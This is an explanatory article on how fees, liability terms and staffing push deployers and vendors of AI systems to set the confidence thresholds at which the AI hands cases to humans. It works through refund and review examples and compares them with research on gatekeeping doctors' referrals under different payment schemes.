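# How commercial incentives shape when an AI defers to a human, and how to audit it

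## What a deferral threshold is and who sets it

An AI system that works on real cases usually has some way to hand a case to a person. For example, a shop might use one to answer customers, one of whom asks for a refund on a $60 jacket that arrived with a torn sleeve. The system looks up the order, checks it against the returns policy, and produces an answer (pay the refund) and an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. It can then pay the refund or pass the conversation to an employee. Developers are building such systems now. *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a post on a forum for Shopify developers, describes a planned agent that refunds up to about $200 without approval, and that pauses and calls in a human after a streak of errors.

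*Deferral* means passing a case to a human. The AI defers when its confidence is below the *deferral threshold*, so a higher threshold means more deferral. *Retained cases* are those the AI settles without a human. The *deferral rate*, which software companies often call the escalation rate, is the share of all cases that goes to a human. The *deployer* is the organisation that runs the system on real cases and bears the running costs, here the shop. The *vendor* is the company that sells the system to the deployer, where the two differ.

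A wrong threshold can cause *under-deferral*, where the AI keeps cases that would have gone better with a human, or *over-deferral*, where it sends humans cases it should have settled. Judging either error requires counting all the downsides, including those for the customer.

### The trade-off and Chow's rule

Machine learning researchers study this problem as *selective prediction*. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes it as a model followed by a gate, which compares a confidence score with a threshold and either releases the model's answer or withholds it. As the gate releases more answers, it also releases more errors.

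This example uses invented numbers to show the trade-off. Suppose a shop's AI receives 1,000 refund requests. It is 98% confident in its decision on 600 of them, 92% on 200, 85% on 100, 75% on 60 and 55% on 40, and its confidence matches how often it is right. A human review costs the shop $4, and a wrong decision costs it $40. The example assumes for now that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Threshold | Cases deferred | Errors on retained cases | Error rate on retained cases | Errors avoided per extra deferral | Total cost |
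|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76 | 7.6% | – | $3,040 |
| 60% | 40 | 58 | 6.0% | 0.45 | $2,480 |
| 80% | 100 | 43 | 4.8% | 0.25 | $2,120 |
| 90% | 200 | 28 | 3.5% | 0.15 | $1,920 |
| 95% | 400 | 12 | 2.0% | 0.08 | $2,080 |

The first deferrals prevent the most errors, because they remove the cases on which the AI does little better than chance. Later deferrals prevent fewer. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies the same mathematics to measurements in physics, shows that the slope of the curve of errors against deferrals equals the deferral threshold. If a system defers every case with more than a 10% chance of error, deferring the next case would prevent a tenth of an error on average.

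The *marginal cases* are the retained cases closest to the threshold, which the AI would have deferred under a slightly stricter rule. With the threshold at 90%, they are the 200 requests on which the AI is 92% confident. It gets 8% of those wrong, more than twice its error rate across all retained cases.

Where should the threshold sit? Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimum rule for a system that recognises patterns and may decline to answer. Let *p* be the probability that the AI's answer is right. Settling the case costs, on average, (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. Rejecting it costs a fixed amount. So the system should reject whenever

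(1 − *p*) × cost of an error > cost of rejection,

which is the same as rejecting whenever *p* falls below 1 − (cost of rejection ÷ cost of an error). For the shop this gives 1 − 4/40, or 90%, the row with the lowest total cost.

The technical literature usually sets the cost of an error to 1 and writes *c* for the cost of rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example with *c* = 0.2, where the system answers whenever its confidence exceeds 0.8, regardless of whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. For a yes-or-no question, the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that *c* has to stay below 0.5, because a random guess has an average cost of 0.5 and would otherwise be at least as good as asking.

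If the cost of a review rises from $4 to $8, the best threshold for the shop drops to 80%, even with the same customers and the same model. The deferral rate falls from 20% to 10%, and the error rate on retained cases rises from 3.5% to 4.8%. Payment and liability affect the threshold by changing the cost of a review and the cost of an error.

The formula can also be used to infer the relative cost of a review from the threshold. A deployer that sets a threshold of 60% on an accurate confidence score is acting as if a review cost 40% as much as an error, even though many deployers will never have written that figure down. It is often easier to decide how many cases the staff can review or how many errors are tolerable. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* treats these two approaches as alternatives to Chow's model and calls them bounded abstention and bounded improvement, respectively.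 Neither requires an explicit cost for a rejection, but the resulting threshold implies one.

All of this assumes that the AI's stated confidence is accurate. *Calibration* is how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Suppose the shop's system is overconfident, and the 200 answers it marks as 92% certain are right only 80% of the time. With the threshold still set at 90%, the shop gets 40 errors from that group instead of 16. Those 40 errors cost $1,600, while reviewing all 200 answers would have cost $800. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper from 2000, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer, which did better on remote-sensing images that combine several sensors.

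Engineers can correct some miscalibration after training, for example by dividing the model's raw scores by a single number chosen to make confidence match accuracy. But this doesn't change how the model ranks its predictions, and Rabanser's thesis shows why calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. If a model is more confident in some wrong answers than in many right ones, no threshold can separate those wrong answers from the right ones.

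### When the human can be wrong too

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection. That is reasonable if the system just declines to answer, but less so if a person then has to decide, because people's accuracy varies from case to case.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced *learning to defer*, which replaces the fixed penalty for deferring in Chow's rule with the human's own expected loss on the case at hand. The paper proved that the two approaches can be made equivalent if the human is equally good at every case. Its example is a model that looks for melanoma and does poorly on the non-pigmented kind. Under Chow's rule, the model should pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if a judge is biased against some group, deferring to that judge on the group's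 cases makes the whole system less fair, however uncertain the model is.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the best rule in its simplest form. If only errors count, the AI should defer when the human is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer. If asking the human has a cost, the human's advantage must be large enough to cover it. In the refund example, the human must be more accurate than the AI by over ten percentage points, because the $4 review cost is a tenth of the $40 error cost. For the 100 requests on which the AI is 85% confident, deferring to reviewers who are right 98% of the time prevents 13 errors worth $520 and costs $400, so it is worthwhile. If reviewers are right only 90% of the time, deferring prevents 5 errors worth $200 and still costs $400. Chow's rule with a flat $4 cost would send these requests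 to a human in both cases.

In the same paper, Mozannar and Sontag give an example where the deferral rule changes what the model should learn. They construct a population of two groups, where the human classifies the larger group perfectly and the model is too simple to fit both. If the model is trained alone to fit everyone, it separates neither group well. Training it together with its deferral rule can let it leave the larger group to the human and classify the smaller one correctly.

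More recent work drops other simplifications. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) study the choice among several experts, each with its own cost and accuracy. An expert may be a person or a larger, more expensive model, though passing a case to a larger model is not deferral in the sense used above, since no human sees it. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) account for human fatigue. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% early in the morning to 71.70% by late morning. A deferral rule that suits the start of the day may therefore be wrong a few hours later. Their system tracks the human's performance on recent cases and adjusts. It beat standard learning to defer on image, chest X-ray and hate speech tasks, though all the experts were simulated.

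The best threshold can also depend on how many cases are already waiting for review. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts with limited capacity. Each deferral takes up expert time and lengthens the wait, so the best threshold changes with the backlog. The system also finds out whether an answer was right only if it deferred the case, which is a problem for anyone checking the threshold too. If the system overestimates its accuracy on some type of question early on, it will stop deferring those questions and no longer get the evidence that would have shown the mistake. The proposed algorithm guards against this by assuming the worst about types of question it has rarely encountered. However, it assumes that the experts are always right, which Madras and colleagues had set out to question.

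### Who receives the case

The people an AI defers to are in rather different positions. In customer service, a worker takes over a live conversation while the customer waits. Fin, a customer service agent from the software company Intercom, hands over at once when a customer clearly asks for a person, and offers to do so when the customer is upset or has repeated themselves across three turns. None of these triggers measures how likely the AI is to be right. The threshold in customer service is therefore often a set of conditions, only some of which relate to confidence.

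An expert reviewer, such as a radiologist or a loan analyst, judges a single case, often without meeting the person it concerns. The reviewer gets the case because of their expertise, and the theory of learning to defer fits this situation best.

The third recipient is a user whom an AI agent asks for permission. An agent acts through software tools, and it defers a proposed action. In *Guardrails and human review*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, the developer puts an approval flag on a tool, such as one that cancels a customer's order, and the run pauses until somebody approves or rejects the action. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests a baseline in which agents read data freely, need one reviewer for low-risk changes, and face stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. This threshold depends on how much harm an action could do (Chow's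 cost of an error), not on how sure the agent is (his *p*). AWS also describes standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a type of operation once and the agent can carry out later operations of that type without asking.

These positions differ in whether the deployer pays for the human's time. The deployer pays the customer service worker and usually the expert, but a user who approves an agent's actions uses their own attention, which doesn't appear in any budget.

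### Who can move the threshold

The *developer*, the company that trains the model, can move the threshold before anyone else sees the system. Mozannar and Sontag's method includes a number, α, that sets how much weight training gives to the model's accuracy on cases the human also gets right. The lower α is, the more of those cases the model leaves to the human. After training, α does not appear on any settings page.

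Vendors choose the defaults and decide what the deployer may change. Zendesk's customer service software has a confidence threshold that runs from 0 to 100 and starts at 60. The company's settings guide shows the client's administrators where to change it, but only for AI agents that match a message to a list of known intents. A message that scores below the threshold gets a default reply, which the deployer can design to bring in a human or to ask the customer to rephrase.

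A vendor may later let deployers change a limit it once fixed. Until December 2025, Zendesk's advanced email agents could complete only one full task before automation ended; Zendesk (2025) then turned that limit into a setting. Other vendors restrict the direction in which deployers can change the threshold. *How to configure escalation rules*, from the marketing software company Klaviyo, explains that such rules can add handovers but never suppress them, although a deployer can still reduce handovers by rewriting the instructions that cause them. Fin's position is less clear. Its *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it* tells deployers that their rules can prevent an escalation as easily as trigger one, but the product's help article says the agent may not follow an instruction to withhold a human from a customer who clearly asks for one.

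The deployer has the most ways to change the deferral threshold. The most visible is a number on a settings page, but the deployer can also write a rule on data, such as escalating any order above a certain value, or a prompt, meaning instructions in ordinary language. One of Fin's example prompts tells the agent to escalate immediately if the customer uses words like "ridiculous". According to Fin, broad instructions cause a sharp rise in escalations, and most customers accept an offer of a human even when the AI could have solved the problem. This is a vendor's claim, given without figures, but if it is right, a sentence in a prompt can change the deferral rate as much as a numerical threshold does.

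Staffing is the least visible of these means. Fin does not offer a human unless the deployer's workflow ends with one. In the model that Saketos and colleagues use, the system keeps every case, however doubtful, once the queue is full. A deployer that cuts its support team in half may therefore lower its effective threshold without changing any settings.

Fin's support team changed its own deferral threshold twice. While prices were changing often, the team did not trust the AI to answer pricing and billing questions accurately, so it sent them all to staff. It improved the help content in the meantime and later returned the questions to the AI. Declan Ivory, who runs customer support at Fin, calls setting the threshold "a business decision, not just a technical one" and recommends making one named person responsible for it.

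Medicine has had a comparable arrangement for much longer. In many health systems, patients first see a family doctor, who acts as a *gatekeeper* and either treats the problem or refers them to a specialist. A referral is effectively a deferral, since the doctor settles most cases and controls access to someone more expensive and often better informed. Health systems have paid these doctors in different ways, some of which make a referral cost the doctor money, and researchers have measured for decades how referrals change when the payment changes. No research record of that length exists for AI systems. The comparison has limits, since a doctor answers to a profession and may see the same patient again next month, while a deployer can alter the treatment of every customer overnight by changing one number.

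## When the deployer's costs differ from everyone's costs

The refund example assumed that the shop pays for both reviews and errors. In practice the shop pays for reviews, but the customer bears much of the cost of errors. If the AI wrongly refuses the refund on the torn jacket, the customer loses $60, and the shop loses something only if the customer complains, goes elsewhere or sues.

A simple cost model shows how far this moves the deferral threshold, and when it raises the threshold instead of lowering it. The figures are illustrative, except for one fee that a vendor actually charges.

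### The threshold with all costs counted

As before, *p* is the probability that the AI is right. A wrong decision does harm *H*, regardless of who makes it or who is harmed. A human review costs *c*, and the human is wrong with probability *e*.

If the AI keeps the case, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*H*. If it defers, the cost is *c* for the review plus *eH* for the mistakes humans make. Keeping the case is at least as good as deferring it when (1 − *p*)*H* ≤ *c* + *eH*. Dividing by *H* and rearranging gives the rule to keep the case when

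*p* ≥ 1 − *e* − *c*/*H*.

This is Mozannar and Sontag's rule, rewritten as a threshold. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves the same condition for software that reads financial documents. It adds that if the right-hand side is zero or less, a review is never worth its cost, however unsure the software is.

Suppose an error does $200 of harm, a review costs $6, and reviewers get 2% of cases wrong. The confidence threshold for acting without review is then 1 − 0.02 − 6/200, or 0.95. At that confidence, both options have an expected cost of $10. Acting alone carries a 5% chance of $200 in harm, and deferring costs $6 for the review plus $4 in expected harm from the reviewer's mistakes.

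With these figures, keeping a case below 0.95 is under-deferral, and deferring one above it is over-deferral.

### The deployer's threshold

Now suppose the deployer bears only a share *a* of the harm from AI errors and a share *b* of the harm from human errors. These shares include every cost to the deployer, such as compensation, fines and lost business. For example, a company that fully compensates every customer who reports a mistake has a share of 0.25 if only one in four affected customers notices and reports it.

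Let the deployer also earn a fee *r* each time the AI finishes a case without a human. A contractor that answers customers on behalf of several retailers might bill them this way. Keeping a case then costs the deployer *a*(1 − *p*)*H* − *r*, and deferring it costs *c* + *beH*. The deployer keeps the case when

*p* ≥ 1 − (*r* + *c* + *b*·*e*·*H*) / (*a*·*H*).

With *a* and *b* both at 0.25 and no fee, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.86. The deployer still pays the full $6 for a review, but an error now costs it $50 instead of $200. It behaves like a deployer that bears all the harm and pays $24 for each review.

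Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves, according to *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026). Adding a fee of that size lowers the threshold further, to about 0.84. The unpaid harm lowers the threshold by nine percentage points, and the fee lowers it by about two more.

Suppose the AI is 85% sure about a case. Keeping the case does $30 of expected harm and deferring it costs $10, so a human should handle it. The deployer bears only $7.50 of the $30, and deferring would cost it $7. Without the fee, it would still defer, because that saves it 50 cents. The $0.99 fee outweighs that saving, so the deployer has the AI keep the case.

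*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the same problem at the scale of whole markets. It uses the term "priced liability wedge" for the degree to which unverified risk affects a company's profits, which is close to *a* here. In the model, a company chooses how much to spend on checking its AI agents' work. Spending rises with the wedge and with the number of agents, and falls towards the minimum as the wedge approaches zero. The result is theoretical, and the paper does not estimate the size of the wedge in any industry.

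When an AI does the checking, its prompt may state the costs. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had one Claude model check drafts written by AI. The prompt said that looking up a line would take 3 minutes and a missed error would lose 10 hours. Checking a whole draft took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 4.5%. In almost every review, the model checked either nothing or every line, and it switched from one to the other near that break-even point. When the stated chance of an error was 5%, where the two options are nearly equal, the model checked every line in 54% of reviews. If the prompt had put the loss from a missed error at 2.5 hours, the break-even point would have been 18%. A deployer that bears a quarter of the harm, and states only that share in the prompt, could therefore greatly reduce checking without mentioning a threshold.

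### What the lower threshold does to 10,000 cases

Suppose 10,000 cases arrive. The AI is right with probability 0.99 on 6,000 of them, 0.92 on 2,000, 0.85 on 1,000 and 0.60 on the last 1,000. As before, an error does $200 of harm, a review costs $6 and human reviewers get 2% of cases wrong.

| Threshold | Cases deferred | AI errors | Human errors | Review cost | Harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
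| 0.95 (all costs counted) | 4,000 | 60 | 80 | $24,000 | $28,000 | $52,000 |
| 0.86 (a quarter of the harm, no fee) | 2,000 | 220 | 40 | $12,000 | $52,000 | $64,000 |
| 0.84 (a quarter of the harm, $0.99 fee) | 1,000 | 370 | 20 | $6,000 | $78,000 | $84,000 |
| 1.00 (defer everything) | 10,000 | 0 | 200 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |

Lowering the deferral threshold from 0.95 to 0.84 cuts the deferral rate from 40% to 10% and saves $18,000 in reviews. Total errors rise from 140 to 390, which adds $50,000 of harm, so the change produces a net loss of $32,000.

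The deployer still gains $8,470. It saves the $18,000, earns $2,970 in fees on the 3,000 extra cases the AI finishes, and bears $12,500 of the added harm. Customers and others outside the company bear the remaining $37,500, and whoever pays the fees is $2,970 worse off.

The fee lowers the threshold only slightly here, but it adds more errors than unpaid harm does. Unpaid harm alone lowers the threshold to 0.86, which moves the 2,000 cases at 0.92 to the AI and adds 120 errors. The fee then lowers it to 0.84, which moves only the 1,000 cases at 0.85 but adds 130 errors, because the AI gets a larger share of them wrong. Those cases happen to lie between the two thresholds. With a different mix of cases, the fee might change nothing. To estimate the damage from a lower threshold, one has to know how many cases lie close to it and how often the AI gets them wrong.

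### The vendor's threshold

When a vendor supplies the AI, the vendor's costs also differ from the deployer's. Suppose the vendor earns $0.99 for each case the AI finishes, pays nothing for reviews, and bears 2% of the harm from AI errors, or $4 per error, and none from human errors. It then prefers the AI to keep every case where the AI's probability of being correct is above 1 − 0.99/4, or about 0.75.

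For a shop that buys the system, the $0.99 is a cost, which makes *r* negative. If the shop bears a quarter of the harm, its threshold rises from 0.86 to 0.88. The shop would rather give the 1,000 cases at 0.85 to its staff, while the vendor would rather collect $990 by having the AI finish them. Both want the AI to keep the cases at 0.92, the shop because it saves on staff and the vendor because it earns the fee, but a customer might want this for a different reason.

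Standard contracts suggest that a vendor's share of the harm could realistically be as small as 2%. Intercom's *Additional Product Terms* give no warranty or indemnity for the AI's output and require customers to check it before relying on it, for example by human review. Intercom's *Terms of Service* cap each side's total liability at the fees for the previous twelve months and rule out claims for consequential losses, with a few exceptions. If the 10,000 cases were a year's work at the 0.84 threshold, and the shop paid only the $0.99 fees, the cap would be $8,910. The AI's errors would have done $74,000 of harm, so the vendor could owe the shop at most 12% of it, and the other terms make even that unlikely.

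Such terms are common. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI vendors with other sellers of online software, using data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. It finds that 88% of the AI vendors cap their own liability, while 38% cap the customer's. 17% of the AI contracts include a warranty that the product will match its documentation, compared with 42% for online software generally.

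The vendor's threshold is very sensitive to its share of the harm because its fee is small. At 1% of the harm, it would want the AI to keep everything above about 0.50. At 10%, it would want a threshold of 0.95, the same as the one that counts all costs. A tenth of the harm is enough to make it that strict because somebody else pays for the reviews. A liability cap weakens this effect, since further errors cost the vendor nothing once it has reached the cap. Contracts can change these shares, which is one way to align the vendor's threshold with the one that counts all costs.

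What triggers the fee also matters. If the vendor earned the $0.99 only when the AI's answer was right, its threshold would rise from 0.75 to about 0.80. The improvement is modest because losing 99 cents is a small penalty for an error that does $200 of harm. A vendor that charges for the computing its model uses earns the same amount whether the model's finished answer stands or goes to a human, although it still has to persuade customers that the product saves them work.

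*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) separates the interests of the model's provider, the firm that uses the model and the employee who supervises it. When the firm pays for computing, the provider bills for the text the model generates and the employee earns a salary, so the firm bears the risk that the work is no good. When the firm pays for results, the provider earns a 20% fee and the employee gets a bonus of 10% on each verified fix. A deployer therefore has to consider how both the supervisor and the vendor are paid, because the two arrangements can create conflicting incentives.

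### When blame leads to over-deferral

So far the shares have lowered the threshold, but they can also raise it if the deployer bears more of the harm from an AI error than from a human one. Suppose the deployer bears all the harm when its AI makes a mistake (*a* = 1), but none when the human reviewer does (*b* = 0), because it can blame the reviewer. With no fee, the threshold is 1 − 6/200, or 0.97. This is two percentage points too high because the deployer ignores the 2% human error rate.

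If somebody else also pays for the review, the threshold rises to 1 and the AI defers everything that has any chance of going wrong. An AI agent that asks its user to approve each action is close to this case, because the developer doesn't pay for the user's time and can point out afterwards that the user clicked "approve".

The effect on the 10,000 cases depends on how far the deployer raises the threshold. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.97 changes nothing, because no cases lie between the two. Deferring everything raises the total cost to $100,000, which is even more than the cost at the lax threshold of 0.84. It also causes 200 errors, compared with 140 at a threshold of 0.95, because humans get 2% of the easiest 6,000 cases wrong and the AI gets only 1% wrong. Deferring everything therefore leaves customers worse off here than a well-chosen threshold would, even though it may look cautious.

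Comparing the two formulas gives a general test. The deployer's threshold is too low whenever

*r* + (1 − *a*)*c* + (*b* − *a*)*eH* > 0,

and too high when this sum is negative. If the deployer bears the same share of both kinds of error, the last term disappears, and any fee or any unpaid harm leads to under-deferral. Over-deferral requires AI errors to cost the deployer more than human errors do, by enough to outweigh the other two terms. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, blame is worth $4 per deferred case to the deployer, so a $0.99 fee would not be enough to reverse it.

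### Which assumptions matter

In the model, the deployer knows *p*. In practice it sees only a confidence score, and some scores identify errors much better than others. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records. Two were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% with human help, the first needed reviews on 39.2% of cases and the second on 29.6%. Better scores would reduce errors and review costs, but would not by themselves close the gap between the two thresholds. The deployer also has too little reason to pay for better scores, because it receives only part of the benefit when they prevent harm.

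Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, choose the review policy that meets a reliability target at the lowest operating cost, which is the cost of running the AI and paying reviewers. Harm to outsiders affects the choice only through the target or an optional limit on severe failures. A deployer that bears little of the harm can set a low target and truthfully report that it has found the cheapest policy that meets it.

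The harm from an error also varies between cases. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a system that predicts when river water will be dangerously warm for salmon. In its main scenario, missing a dangerous day costs as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm costs as much as three. If the reviewer is always right, the system should defer a "safe" prediction when the risk of error exceeds 1%, but a "dangerous" one only when it exceeds 33.3%, so no single threshold works for both. Estimating risks as low as 1% is also difficult. The more elaborate risk estimator that Yu and colleagues built ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did, but its decisions cost the equivalent of 0.567 reviews per day, against 0.416 for Chow's rule.

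The gap between the two thresholds narrows as the harm grows, as long as the deployer's share stays the same. If an error does $2,000 of harm and the deployer bears a quarter with no fee, the thresholds are 0.977 and 0.968. At $20 of harm, they are 0.68 and below zero, so the deployer never defers. But the deployer's share may well shrink as the harm grows. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, draws on the established result in the economics of liability that a company cannot pay more than its reachable assets, whatever a court awards. An uninsured company with $1 million that does $10 million of harm bears at most a tenth of it.

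The law can make deployers bear a larger share of the cost of harm by making harm easier to prove. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, notes that the European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which gives claimants rights to evidence and lets courts presume a defect in some technically complex cases. The effect on when AI systems defer to humans will depend on which harms lead to claims.

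The cost of a review, *c*, and the human error rate, *e*, also depend on how early the AI defers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in August 2024. Some workers supervised an AI that handled standard enquiries, and they took over when it ran into trouble. When they took over because a question was beyond the AI, the chats lasted 19.1% longer than comparable chats that a human handled throughout, with no measurable loss of quality. When they took over because the customer was frustrated, the chats lasted 40.8% longer, customers were six percentage points more likely to contact the company again about the same problem, and ratings were 0.928 points lower on a five-point scale. A threshold based only on the AI's final confidence does not account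 for this effect of timing.

The reviewer's mistakes may also depend on what the AI has already suggested. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a reviewer who is more accurate than the AI may still rationally accept its answer, if working out the case takes more effort than the likely improvement is worth to them. Paying reviewers for accuracy helps less as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to find, and in the model of *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), the payment needed to keep them trying grows without limit.

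A reviewer who approves everything has the same error rate as the AI, so *e* = 1 − *p* and deferring only adds the cost of the review. This can cause under-deferral even when nobody's interests conflict. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that can tell a shelf is about to collapse when its operator cannot. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Since asking has a cost and would change nothing, the robot does not ask, and the shelf collapses. If the operator understood the question as a warning, she would stop the robot and both would be better off. Teaching reviewers to treat a deferral as a warning might therefore solve this problem, while making the deployer pay for all the harm would not.

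However, human error does not explain the gap between the thresholds. If *a* = *b*, a higher error rate lowers both thresholds by the same amount. When reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold based on all costs is 0.87 and the deployer's is 0.78, still nine points apart. Cheaper reviews narrow the gap. At $2 per review and the original 2% error rate, the thresholds are 0.97 and 0.94.

Reputation and repeat business can also narrow the gap by raising the deployer's share of the harm. Suppose each error carries a 25% chance of losing a customer who would have brought in $200 of profit. That adds $50 to the deployer's cost of an error and doubles its share to 0.5. Without a fee, its threshold rises from 0.86 to 0.92. With the $0.99 fee, the deployer would have to bear about 58% of the harm before it deferred the 2,000 cases at 0.92. Reputation could also make the deployer defer too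 often if the public is much less forgiving of an AI's mistakes than of a human's.

This only works if people notice the error, connect it with the company and can switch to another one. A frequent shopper often can, but someone appealing a denied insurance claim may have no choice until the policy ends. Even where customers can leave, the company may not see the warning signs. In the Taobao experiment, average ratings for the enquiries eligible for AI fell by 0.412 points, while the rate of repeat contacts did not measurably change. A manager who tracked only speed and repeat contacts would have seen faster service and no harm. The ratings were also incomplete, since customers rated only 17% of all chats.

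Competition helps if customers can compare how often companies make mistakes, but makes matters worse if they can compare only price and speed. In the 10,000-case example, reviews cost $2.40 per case at a threshold of 0.95 and $0.60 at 0.84, so a company using the higher threshold has to charge more or earn less. Competition among AI vendors also matters. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) warns that if a few providers come to dominate, only buyers with enough market power to set their own terms will be able to tie payment to results. A small shop would then have to accept the vendor's terms and whatever deferral policy they encourage.

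## How gatekeeping doctors responded to payment

The cost model predicts that deployers will defer less if they earn money on the cases they keep, and more if someone else pays for the human. Studies of family doctors' referrals offer a test of both predictions. Most found a change in the predicted direction, though usually a modest one.

### Three ways to pay a gatekeeper

Under *fee-for-service*, a doctor earns a fee for each service. Under *capitation*, the doctor receives a fixed payment for each enrolled patient, whatever care the patient receives. Under *fundholding*, an English scheme of the 1990s, family practices paid for some hospital care from a budget and kept any surplus.

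| Payment | If the doctor treats the patient | If the doctor refers the patient | Expected effect on referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | Earns a fee | Earns nothing | Fewer |
| Capitation | Spends time for no extra pay | Saves that time at no cost | More |
| Fundholding | Spends time for no extra pay | Uses up part of the practice's budget | Fewer |

A salary creates much the same incentive as capitation, since the doctor earns nothing extra for treating the patient. *International developments in revenues and incomes of general practitioners* describes the same expected effects for fees, salaries and capitation, but points out that doctors also respond to ethical considerations and professional standards.

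In the cost model, *r* is the payment for keeping a case, and fee-for-service makes it positive. Capitation makes *r* negative because treating the patient takes the doctor's time. It also sets *c*, the cost of asking someone else, to zero. If the specialist never makes mistakes, the resulting threshold is above 1, so the doctor refers everyone.

Allard, Jelovac and Léger (2011) reach the same conclusion with a fuller model in *Treatment and referral decisions under different physician payment mechanisms*. A patient has either a mild illness or a severe one with the same symptoms, such as a skin spot that may or may not be cancer. The doctor's diagnosis is right with a probability between 50% and 100%, depending on skill. The doctor can treat only the mild illness. The specialist always gives the right treatment but costs more. If the doctor treats a severe case as mild, the patient gets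 worse and needs the specialist anyway. Doctors care about their income and, to varying degrees, about their patients' health.

The best policy depends on the doctor's skill. Suppose 80% of patients have the mild illness, an unnecessary referral wastes $100, and a missed severe case costs $1,000 in lost health and later treatment. Referring everyone then costs an average of $80 per patient, treating everyone without referral costs $200, and following the diagnosis costs $280 times the chance that it is wrong. So doctors who are right more than about 71% of the time should follow their diagnosis, and less accurate doctors should refer everyone.

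Under capitation, all doctors in the model refer every patient, even those doctors whose diagnoses are always right. Referring saves the doctor the cost of treatment, and fully insured patients are never worse off with a specialist, so selfish and caring doctors make the same choice. Under fee-for-service, income and concern for the patient can conflict. Doctors who care little about their patients treat everyone, even when they know the illness is severe. Caring doctors refer everyone if they are poor at diagnosis and follow their diagnosis if they are good at it.

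Fundholding leads to much the same behaviour as fee-for-service, because a practice that treats the patient itself avoids the specialist's bill. But when the doctor's own care is expensive compared with the specialist's, fundholding can produce almost as many referrals as capitation.

Capitation keeps the family doctor's own costs low, but in this model it also sends the most patients to expensive specialists, even though people often expect it to contain costs. Real doctors on capitation don't refer everyone, so the model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

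### English practices with a budget

The best evidence on fundholding comes from its abolition. Patients of the National Health Service (NHS) need a family doctor's referral to see a specialist, except in an emergency. From 1991, larger practices could choose to become fundholders, which meant holding a budget for some planned operations. They could not pay a surplus to their doctors as income, but they could spend it on the practice's premises, which the doctors might later sell at a profit. Overspending had few consequences, since the local health authority often covered the deficit. By 1997, more than half the population belonged to a fundholding practice. A new government then closed the scheme to new practices and ended it in April 1999.

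*The Effects of Budgets on Doctors Behaviour* (Dusheiko, Gravelle and colleagues, 2003) models each practice as referring every patient whose expected benefit exceeds a threshold. Raising this threshold reduces referrals, so it works in the opposite direction to the deferral threshold used so far. The referral threshold depends on the price the practice faces. For an operation costing £1,000, a fundholder paid the full amount from its budget. For other practices, the health authority paid, which in effect shared the cost among about 100 practices, or £10 each. After 1999 all practices belonged to groups, typically of 21 practices, so each practice's share was about £48.

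Practices volunteered for fundholding, which makes a simple comparison misleading because those that already referred few patients may have been more willing to join. Dusheiko and colleagues therefore used *difference in differences*, comparing the change in admissions at former fundholders with the change at other practices over the same period. This method cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national drive to shorten waiting lists.

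The data covered 7,105 practices for the two years before fundholding was abolished and the two years after. In 1997/98, fundholders had about 3.4 fewer planned admissions per 1,000 patients than other practices, after adjusting for differences in their patients and doctors; the average was about 61.5 per 1,000. By 2000/01, when all practices faced the same rules, the gap had shrunk to about 1.5. The paper attributes the 57% of the gap that disappeared to the budget, and the remaining 43% to differences between the practices that joined and those that did not. The budget had reduced fundholders' planned admissions by about 3.3%.

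The published version, *The effect of financial incentives on gatekeeping doctors* (2006), reports a somewhat larger effect. After fundholding ended, former fundholders' admissions for operations covered by the budget rose by 3.5% to 5.1%, and by about 8% at practices that had joined early. According to the blog Healthcare Economist (2006), the published article puts the original gap at 7.3% and attributes about 60% of it to incentives.

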